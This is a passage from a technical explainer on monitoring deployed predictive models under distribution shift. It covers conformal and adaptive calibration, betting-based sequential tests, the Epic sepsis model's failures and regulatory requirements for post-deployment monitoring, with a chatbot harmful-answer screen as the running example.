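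For independent cases, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. In the Spanish shift that distance is 0.3, because the probability of a Spanish answer rises by 30 points. A slightly sharper version of the bound then allows the miss rate to rise by up to 51 points, but it actually rises by 3.75. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the scores. If the scores of Spanish and English answers are 0.2 apart, the spring and autumn scores are 0.06 apart, and the bound falls to about 12 points, which is still about three times the actual rise.

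The bound is more useful for choosing weights. A natural choice is $w_i=\rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ slightly below 1, which gradually discounts old cases. If the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per case, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. After a sudden change $k$ cases ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho$ = 0.99 and ten labelled harmful answers a day, a sudden change can reduce coverage by up to 37 percentage points after ten days, but only up to 5 after thirty. The discounting also reduces the effective sample size to about 200, however many old cases the company has.

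Barber and colleagues tested these weights on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power flowed between two states. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the flow was noisier. Weights with $\rho$ = 0.99 raised coverage to 89.0%. Fitting the prediction model itself with the same emphasis on recent data gave 89.3% and produced narrower intervals than the ordinary method. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, all three methods covered 90% to 91%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from coverage to other losses.

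The company could not calculate the bound for its own traffic, because total variation distance is almost impossible to measure. The bound compares each old case with a new one, and the company may have no labelled sample of today's traffic. Even large samples would not be enough to measure the distance, as Ben-David's example of the 100th decimal digit shows. Barber and colleagues reply that users need only qualitative knowledge, such as that drift is gradual, but they leave open how to tell from the data whether the loss of coverage is large.

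Robust methods assume a limit on the shift and calibrate for the worst case within it. In 2020, Maxime Cauchois and colleagues proposed one that limits the shift using f-divergences, a family of measures, including total variation, based on the ratio of two densities. If the company assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.02, no event can become more than 2 percentage points more likely, so it can calibrate to 3% instead of 5% and allow 29 misses instead of 49.

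As the limit grows, the calibration target quickly becomes much stricter. Another member of the family, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of $(w(x)-1)^2$ over the old data. For the Spanish shift it is exactly 1. But a limit of 1 also admits shifts that fall entirely on the answers the screen misses. To stay within 5% under all of them, the company would have to calibrate to 0.23%, which allows one miss in 1,000. It would have to keep to this target even when no shift occurs, and it cannot use the calibration data to decide which limit to choose.

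### Correcting the threshold as errors arrive

The third approach requires no knowledge of the shift, but it needs the true label soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the recent errors to adjust the error rate at which they calibrate. Let $\alpha$ be the target and $\alpha_t$ the working level at step $t$. For the screen, the working level is the share of calibration answers that the threshold may miss. After each labelled harmful answer, the company sets

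$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\gamma$ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.95 points and a catch raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 catches cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the screen blocks everything until it recovers. If it rises above 1, the screen lets everything through.

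This gives the method a guarantee for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof relies on the level staying between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Below 0 the screen makes no errors, so the level can only rise, and above 1 it makes only errors, so the level can only fall. The level's net change is $\gamma$ times the sum of the differences $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$, so that sum is bounded too.

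With a step of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, the bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 answers and about 1 point after 10,000. At ten answers a day, it takes almost three years to reach 10,000. However, the same proof gives a much tighter bound on excess misses, which are what the company cares about. The level starts at 0.05 and cannot fall below −0.01, so the number of misses can never exceed 5% of the answers by more than (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6. The 9.6-point bound is larger because it also covers the case where the screen misses too few.

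The table shows what the choice of step affects. The first figure holds for any data. The other two are approximations that assume the calibration scores match the traffic before the shift.

| Step $\gamma$ | Most misses above 5% of answers | Answers needed to halve the excess after the Spanish shift | Standard deviation of the true miss rate with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51 | 400 | 0.5 points |
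| 0.005 | 11 | 80 | 1.1 points |
| 0.01 | 6 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of stock prices, with a coverage target of 90%. They refitted their model to the latest 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over windows of 500 days. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it varied no more than the results of independent draws with a 90% chance of success. Their main comparison showed four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 that they examined. Coverage swung much more widely when they used a score that did not divide each error by the predicted volatility.

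Adaptive conformal inference controls only errors that either happen or don't. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended it to any bounded loss and called the result rolling risk control. They move a dial $\theta$, with higher values meaning more caution:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\gamma(\ell_t-r),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the latest loss and $r$ the limit. The proof requires the loss to be below $r$ when the dial is very high and above $r$ when it is very low. The average loss then approaches $r$, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Timans and colleagues add that the rule relies on more caution lowering the risk, which is not true of every system.

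Both methods need labels to arrive quickly. If reviewers label ten answers a day and each label arrives a week late, 70 answers are always waiting, and up to 70 more misses can occur before the rule reacts to them. Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only labelled answers. It extends to the rest of the traffic, with some sampling error, only if the labelled answers are a random sample.

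### Useless sets with a perfect average

A company could meet the long-run guarantee without a model by blocking everything for 19 harmful answers and letting the twentieth through, which gives a miss rate of exactly 5%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) makes this objection for prediction sets, where the equivalent trick is to alternate between sets that contain every label and sets that contain none. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) also describes the online guarantee as a weaker one, for cases where the shift may be large, sudden and unknown.

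Adaptive conformal inference uses the model's scores, so it normally does better than this, but its bound is no tighter when it does. Raising the step to 1 tightens the bound from 96/$T$ to 1.95/$T$, but a single miss at a working level of 5% then makes the screen block everything for roughly the next 18 harmful answers.

An honest average can also hide failures that matter. Feldman and colleagues applied rolling risk control to a model that estimates the distance to every point in a driving video, and required its intervals to cover 80% of the pixels. Average coverage was 80.00%. Yet in 17% of the frames, the intervals covered less than 60% of the pixels in the centre of the image. When the researchers added a second dial to limit such frames to 10%, the rate fell to 9.9%, and overall coverage rose to about 86%. This works for any failure that someone has thought of in advance. (The original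 intervals were also 18 metres long on average, so accurate coverage didn't make them precise.)

One reply to the objection is to bound the error at each time step. Gibbs and Candès do this by assuming that a randomly changing hidden state determines the distribution. If the ideal working level moves by 0.00005 per answer on average, the best step size is 0.01. Even in the most favourable case, their bound allows the miss rate to differ from the target by typically 10 percentage points, which is little help when the target is 5%. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes the need to pick one step size by running several at once and favouring those that have recently done well.

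Another reply borrows regret from online learning. Each threshold incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from the score that follows, and regret is the total penalty minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Jumping between extremes leads to high regret. But low regret and correct coverage are separate properties. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the coverage guarantee of adaptive conformal inference was not derived from its regret bound, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives conditions under which a stronger form of low regret implies long-run coverage. Liang and colleagues object that the best fixed threshold is a poor standard when the data drift, because every fixed threshold may perform badly.

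They propose measuring, at every step, how far the probability of coverage given the past is from the target. In the trick with 19 blocked answers, the distance is 5 points for 19 answers and 95 points for the twentieth, or 9.5 points on average. For an ordinary threshold calibrated on 1,000 answers from stable traffic, it is about half a point. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, checks for signs of drift to decide which past cases belong in the calibration set. They prove that no method can improve on its worst-case performance by more than a logarithmic factor, whether the changes are sudden or gradual. The proof assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of a chatbot's traffic.

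### What a tight average costs on stable data

A company rarely knows whether its traffic is stable, so it wants one method that works well either way. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, asked when this is possible. They require the observed error rate after $T$ cases to lie within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of the target for every possible sequence, where a larger $\beta$ means a stricter requirement. They then add up the distances between the true error rate and the target over all $T$ steps of a stable stream.

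For ordinary split conformal prediction, which recalibrates on all past cases, this total grows like $\sqrt T$. When $\beta$ is at most 1/2, a method can meet the requirement on every sequence and still match that rate on stable data. When $\beta$ is larger, the total must grow at least as fast as $T^\beta$. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has $\beta = 1$, so its miss rate keeps fluctuating. Shrinking the steps over time helps, but the total still grows faster than necessary.

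Even a perfect threshold, with a true miss rate of exactly 5%, has lucky and unlucky runs. Over 10,000 harmful answers, it misses 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 22, and in about one run in six it misses more than 522. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.01 never allows more than 506 misses, so after too many misses it must block harmless answers that a perfect threshold would let through.

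Gui and colleagues recommend using the ordinary split conformal threshold and overriding it only when the error count is about to leave its permitted range. With $\beta$ = 1/2 and $\kappa$ = 1, the range after 10,000 answers is 500 misses plus or minus 100. The company would enforce only the upper limit, because enforcing the lower one would mean adding misses. Its observed miss rate over those answers could not exceed 6%, however the traffic changed. On stable traffic, chance alone would very rarely trigger an override.

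## 2021 to 2026: Failures in hospitals and the duty to monitor

Every method that corrects a threshold in use needs labels collected after launch. Hundreds of US hospitals used the same program to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills unless treated early. In 2021, researchers published what they described as the first independent check of the program.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

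Epic Systems' electronic health record software included a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a random stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan researchers found 0.63.

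At Michigan's threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and doctors gave all but 183 of them antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped those 183, or one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

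Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The point about the threshold is weak, because AUC does not depend on any threshold and a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of cases. Part of the gap is better explained by the two sides' different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. A model can therefore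 have two quite different error rates on the same patients, depending on who defines sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely have used the other's threshold. Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

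These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as misses, the 60% falls to 42%.

### A sudden change and a slow one

When COVID-19 arrived, nurses at Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared two weeks of alerts, one three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

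A control chart would have signalled this slightly before the nurses did. With a usual share of 9% and about 290 patients, the three-sigma limit is about 14%. The average share passed 15% in the third week, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. But the chart couldn't have shown whether the alerts were wrong, and the researchers did not measure their accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may have needed attention.

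Slow changes are easier to miss. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how it fared on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 2011 | 7.6% | 2.8% |

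The formula's overestimate of risk grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged. But a surgeon with typical patients and a 5% death rate in 2011 would have had almost twice the average death rate and still appeared to do better than the formula predicted.

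Newer methods had the same problem. Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury, from logistic regression to neural networks, using admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012, all seven overestimated the risk, while their AUC stayed at roughly 0.75. The share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years, even though patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. Someone monitoring only the patients' characteristics would have expected the share to rise.

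Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that did not change after launch, all in one large healthcare organisation. Probability calibration drifted in all four, often before AUC did. The drift was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patients. That would be useful because a hospital can count missing data without waiting for labels. But four anonymous systems in one organisation are a small sample, and the association does not show that missing or late data caused the drift.

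### When the alert prevents the outcome

A model's predictions can also go wrong because doctors act on them. Developers train the model on patients whose doctors did not have its advice. Once doctors treat the patients it flags, they prevent some of the predicted cases. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened without that treatment. Researchers use the term performativity for a model's effect on the outcomes it predicts.

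Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 50 of the flagged patients and 25 of the others would develop sepsis. Suppose also that prompt treatment prevents four in five cases, and that only flagged patients receive it.

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on every alert | Staff act on one alert in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 100 flagged | 50 | 10 | 40 |
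| Sepsis among the other 900 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 67% | 29% | 62% |

The model is the same in all three columns. When staff act on every alert, the hospital has the fewest sepsis cases, but the model's measured performance is at its worst. A monitor would raise an alarm, and a developer who retrained the model on these data would train it to rate such patients as low risk. If staff then tire of alerts and act on only one in four, sepsis cases rise from 35 to 65 and the model appears to improve.

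The bias can also go the other way. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version went live and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out two opposing effects that cancelled out.

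Withholding the alert for a random share of flagged patients would give an unbiased answer. In the example, estimating the 50% to within 10 points would mean withholding it for about 100 patients. About 40 of them would develop sepsis that treatment could have prevented, so an ethics committee would be very unlikely to agree. Even a milder design, running both versions of Epic's model silently, was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts.

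A hospital could instead check the model only on patients whom staff chose not to treat. Jean Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can cause false alarms, because untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks and because doctors' trust in a model changes. They adapted the CUSUM chart to track errors among comparable patients. Their method is valid if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, or if the effect of any missing factor stays constant over time. It takes longer to detect a problem when doctors trust the model, because few high-risk patients then go untreated.

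Another option is to correct for the effect of treatment. If treatment prevents 80% of cases, the 10 cases observed among flagged patients would have been 50 without it. But a hospital that believed the figure was 70% would calculate 33, and wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated. The simplest check is to count all sepsis cases, flagged or not. In the example, this gives 75, 35 and 65, which ranks the three situations correctly. In a real hospital, the total also depends on the season and on which patients come in.

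### Monitoring as a series of tests

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring after release, with stated error rates, to be standard for medical AI. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and others, which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after release. The review looked for gaps in reporting, so the makers of some of the other 91% may have had plans they did not disclose.

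Their proposal has four steps:

1. Test whether the inputs, the label frequencies or the relation between them have changed.
2. If so, test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$, which the hospital chooses on clinical grounds.
3. If it has, find the groups of patients with the largest fall.
4. Collect more labels in those groups and recalibrate the model.

With $M_0$ as the performance before release and $M_1$ as the performance now, the second step compares

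$$H_0: M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: M_0-M_1>\tau.$$

A variant tests $M_1$ against a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the distribution of errors across groups has changed. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15% for women and falls from 15% to 10% for men, the average error rate may stay the same, but the joint distribution of sex and errors changes.

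Waiting for an alarm from unlabelled data before checking performance saves fewer labels than it seems to, because a concept shift, as with EuroSCORE, does not show up in such data. A hospital that followed this order could go years without checking performance.

The choice of null hypothesis matters even more. Here the null hypothesis is that the model performs adequately, so a hospital with little data will usually find nothing wrong. Suppose a sepsis model must catch at least 60% of cases but now catches only 50%. With 50 labelled sepsis cases and a 5% false alarm rate, the test flags the model only if it caught 23 or fewer, which happens about one time in three. Dolin and colleagues recommend their test for demonstrating sustained performance, but that requires the opposite null hypothesis, that the model is inadequate. The model would then have to catch at least 37 of the 50 cases to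 pass, instead of 24. A regulator who asks for "a statistical test" without specifying the null hypothesis could get either version.

Dolin and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks of alternatives. Models that keep learning need frequent labels and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Bayesian methods for detecting changes need prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which seldom holds among hospital patients. The last objection partly applies to their own proposal, because it assumes that patients within each period are independent, and an outbreak on one ward would violate that. They leave out language models and other generative systems.

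### The case against compulsory tests

The first difficulty is obtaining enough labels. The test above needs about 150 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. In the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, 3.3% of visits involved sepsis, so finding 150 cases would take about 4,500 visits. Hospitals can label these visits automatically from their records, but the labels do not always match a doctor's review.

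Running many tests also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 models every month, overall and in four groups of patients, runs 100 tests a month. At the 5% level, it can expect five false alarms a month when nothing is wrong. Staff who already ignore the models' alerts would soon ignore the monitor's too. A Bonferroni correction would control the false alarms but raise the number of sepsis cases needed per test from 150 to about 410. Dolin and colleagues point to newer, less strict procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false.

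*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints from about 200 outside experts and from officials at more than ten US agencies. Participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, that qualified people are hard to hire, and that approval for a field study can take months. Some also worried that an organisation will try to improve whatever number it has to report until that number is no longer a useful measure.

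These are good objections to applying one rule to every model. They are much weaker for a sepsis alarm, because the hospital already records the outcome and its nurses already spend time on false alerts.

### What regulators require

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey expects this to benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

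A US law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on changes to a device, such as retraining its model, and then make them without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each change, the tests it must pass and an assessment of its risks. The manufacturer therefore has to propose its own statistical criterion. The agreement covers changes to the device, but EuroSCORE failed because its formula was not updated as surgery changed.

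According to Dolin and colleagues, the FDA's guidelines on medical software emphasise "statistically valid" monitoring of real-world performance for devices that stay the same. The phrase does not specify a tolerance, false alarm rate or sample size. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public which measures, data sources and triggers for action to use.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of August 2026 for uses such as hiring and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 72 specifies no statistical test or error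 rate, so a provider that reads customer complaints every quarter and one that tests each week's labelled cases against a stated tolerance could both claim to comply.

Technical standards could fill the gap, but few exist. The document by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published as AI 800-4, imposes no duties. It quotes a participant who complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what baseline to start from or how large a deviation should trigger a review, and detecting drift was itself on the list of unsolved problems. Even the definitions conflict, since one of the works it reviews found that ISO standards and the AI Act disagree on what an AI system is. (A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics of test scores.)

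The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that UK regulators adopt a common statistical framework, with requirements for uncertainty, subgroups and robustness. It also calls for clear evidence of performance under distribution shift for any high-stakes use of AI, and a statement of distributional assumptions and limitations for any public-sector use. It criticises claims about live facial recognition that lack confidence intervals or results for different groups. The recommendations are more specific than Article 72, but neither specifies how large a fall in performance is acceptable or how quickly someone must notice it.

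A duty to monitor a system for its lifetime also means testing it repeatedly, and with ordinary tests each repeat adds to the chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and since 2021 researchers have adapted them to models in use.

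## 2021 to 2026: Continuous tests of a model's risk

### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose the company recalculates the screen's miss rate each time reviewers label another harmful answer, and plans to act once the rate is significantly above 5%. An ordinary test has a fixed chance of a false alarm at each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as checks are repeated. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this by drawing up to 1,000 yes-or-no losses with a true average of 60% and calculating the usual lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. They counted an error whenever the bound was above the true average. With a single check at a sample size fixed in advance, the error rate stayed near 10%. With a check after every new loss, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. A bound based on betting kept the error rate at or below 10% in both situations.

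Even a few dozen checks can make it likely that at least one confidence interval misses the true value. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated three years of monthly checks on a model of loans. Each month's 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but all 36 intervals did so in only about 15% of runs.

The obvious fix is to divide the permitted error among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules for a total of 10%. One gives the first look 5% and halves the allowance at each later look. The other makes the allowance for look $i$ proportional to $1/i^2$. If a look comes after every 25 cases, the second schedule gives the fortieth look, at 1,000 cases, about 0.004%. The bound at that look is about three times as far from the observed average as a single-look bound would be. Under the halving schedule, the interval never narrows because the shrinking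 allowance offsets the gain from more data.

Both schedules make the intervals wider than necessary because they treat each look as a separate chance to err, although successive looks share nearly all their data. In Xu's simulations, intervals that divided the error this way were about 40% wider after 240 looks than a confidence sequence built for continuous use.

### Betting against the limit

Ville's gambler suggests a better test. Suppose somebody maintains that the screen's risk never exceeds a limit $\alpha$, and a gambler with \$1 bets against this. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th labelled answer and $\nu_i$ the gambler's stake. After $t$ answers the gambler has

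$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\nu_i(\ell_i-\alpha)\big).$$

The gambler must choose each stake before seeing the loss, and keep it between 0 and $1/\alpha$ so that the wealth cannot become negative. If the expected loss never exceeds $\alpha$, no bet is favourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The company can check the wealth after every answer and raise an alarm at \$20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

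Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the observer chooses to stop, as long as that choice uses only the data seen so far. Tests based on this property are called anytime-valid.

With a limit of 5%, a stake of 1/0.95 doubles the gambler's wealth at each miss and multiplies it by 18/19, or about 0.947, at each catch. If the true miss rate is 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

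$$0.1\ln 2+0.9\ln\tfrac{18}{19}=0.0207$$

per answer. Since $\ln 20$ is 3.0, the wealth reaches \$20 after about 145 labelled answers. At ten a day, this takes about two weeks.

The factors 2 and 18/19 equal the ratios 10%/5% and 90%/95%, so this product is exactly Wald's likelihood ratio for a miss rate of 10% against one of 5%. The betting form is more general because it also works for graded losses, which may have no explicit likelihood. For example, an answer with a loss of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.26.

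The answers do not have to be independent either, but the limit then applies to each answer's expected loss given everything that came before. A trick that spreads on a forum could push the expected loss above the limit for a week, even if the average for the year stayed below 5%.

### Choosing the stake

Any stake in the permitted range gives a valid test, but a poorly chosen stake may detect very little. If the true miss rate is 7%, the gambler who doubles at each miss tends to lose money, even though the screen is over its limit. This gambler never reaches \$20 in about one case in four. A smaller stake, which multiplies wealth by 1.4 at a miss, suits a 7% rate better. The table gives the approximate number of labelled answers before the alarm.

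| Bet | True miss rate 7% | True miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth doubles at a miss | May never reach \$20 | 145 |
| Wealth grows by 40% at a miss | 800 | 205 |
| Half the money on each bet | 980 | 165 |

(The real averages are slightly higher, because wealth usually jumps past \$20 instead of landing on it.)

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the gambler bets on a rate of 80% when the true rate is 55% and gathers no useful evidence, although the hypothesis under test is false. Its remedy is a mixture, which splits the money equally between two bets, as in the last row of the table. Each bet is a fair game, so the combination is too, and the better bet soon holds most of the money. The gambler always has at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced, so splitting the money delays the alarm much less than choosing the wrong bet.

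The gambler can also learn the stake from earlier losses. Timans and colleagues use

$$\nu_t=\frac{\hat\mu-\alpha}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\alpha)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the average and variance of the losses so far. They set the stake to zero when this is negative and cap it at $1/(2\alpha)$. At a 10% miss rate the stake settles at about 0.54, half the ideal. The alarm then takes about 180 answers instead of 145, plus the time needed to learn the rate, but nobody has to guess the 10% beforehand.

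### Confidence sequences for a moving risk

The company may want an interval for the miss rate as well as an alarm. The betting method described earlier bets against each candidate rate and discards the rates against which it makes a large profit. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this is valid only if all the model's losses have the same expected value. The risk in a chatbot's traffic changes over time, so they define the running risk as the average risk over all time steps so far.

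A betting interval can exclude the true running risk. Suppose the screen misses 10% of harmful answers on weekdays and none at weekends, so its running risk settles near 7.1%. A gambler who bets against 7.1% only on weekdays will keep increasing their winnings, so the method discards the correct value.

An empirical Bernstein bound prevents this by giving every answer the same weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a version that Steven Howard and colleagues published in 2021. It measures how far each loss lies from a prediction $\hat\ell_i$, such as the average of the earlier losses, and adds up the squares:

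$$V_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2.$$

The margin around the observed average is $u(V_t)/t$, with the function $u$ computed numerically so that the interval holds at all times at once. When losses vary little, $V_t$ grows slowly and the interval is narrow. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with a constant risk, the betting bound was generally tighter only in small samples, so the extra generality widened the interval only slightly.

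Betting still works under drift, but the choice of method depends on the hypothesis. If the company requires the risk to stay below 5% at every step, each bet against that requirement is unfavourable or fair while the requirement holds, so the wealth product remains valid however the risk moves below the limit. If the company cares only about the running risk, it needs the empirical Bernstein bound.

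### An alarm for harmful shifts

So far the limit has been a fixed number. A company that wants to know whether the screen has become worse since its release must also allow for uncertainty about how good it was then. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound $U$ on the original risk from a fixed labelled sample, and a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk in use, which they update with each new label. With $\tau$ as the tolerance, they raise an alarm when

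$$L_t>U+\tau.$$

If $U$ fails with probability at most $\delta_S$ and the probability that the sequence $L_t$ ever fails is at most $\delta_T$, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. The rule ignores any shift that does not raise the running risk by more than the tolerance, however much the inputs change.

The size of the original sample strongly affects how many labelled answers are needed to detect a rise in the miss rate. Suppose the screen missed 40 of 1,000 harmful answers before release. With $\delta_S$ = 2.5%, the exact upper bound on the miss rate is 5.4%, so a tolerance of one percentage point puts the alarm line at 6.4%. If the true rate is 7% from launch, even an ideally chosen bet needs more than 12,000 labelled answers to show that the rate is above the line. At ten a day, this would take over three years. If the screen had instead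 missed 400 of 10,000 harmful answers before release, the line would fall to 5.4%, and detecting the same 7% rate would take about 1,600 labelled answers.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the rule on MNIST-C, an artificially damaged version of the MNIST digits. They trained a small neural network on clean digits, set the rule to tolerate a rise of up to 10 percentage points in its error rate, and fed the network images in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, clean digits caused no alarm. Of the types of damage they highlight, blurring the image and drawing a zigzag over it were benign, but moving the digit sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm, even though the moved digits look the least damaged to a person. Five separately trained networks gave the same result.

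Their second test used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corrupted images. The model gave a set of labels for each image, calibrated so that, with 95% confidence, the set would miss the true label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm. A company that tested for any change in the images would have had to investigate the lighter fog too.

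These experiments show that the rule can distinguish harmful damage from harmless damage. But the damage was present from the first image and every label was available immediately, which made detection easier than in practice. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts the rule to scarce labels.

### Monitoring every threshold

After an alarm, the company knows that its present threshold has failed, but it also needs to know whether another would work. Timans and colleagues therefore run one gambler for every candidate threshold. For each labelled answer, they work out what the loss would have been at each threshold and update each gambler's wealth. They drop a threshold when its gambler's wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If they drop every threshold, changing the threshold cannot help and the model itself needs attention.

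They require the risk to stay within the limit at every moment, which is stricter than limiting the running risk. In their first experiment, a classifier had to recognise photographs from CIFAR-10 and flag pictures of house numbers as outliers, while the share of house numbers rose in steps. The limit on the error rate and the permitted false alarm probability were both 10%. A simple running average of the errors followed the true risk closely but rejected many thresholds too early. The wealth product kept false alarms within their limit but had a longer delay, though it was faster than the other methods with the same guarantee.

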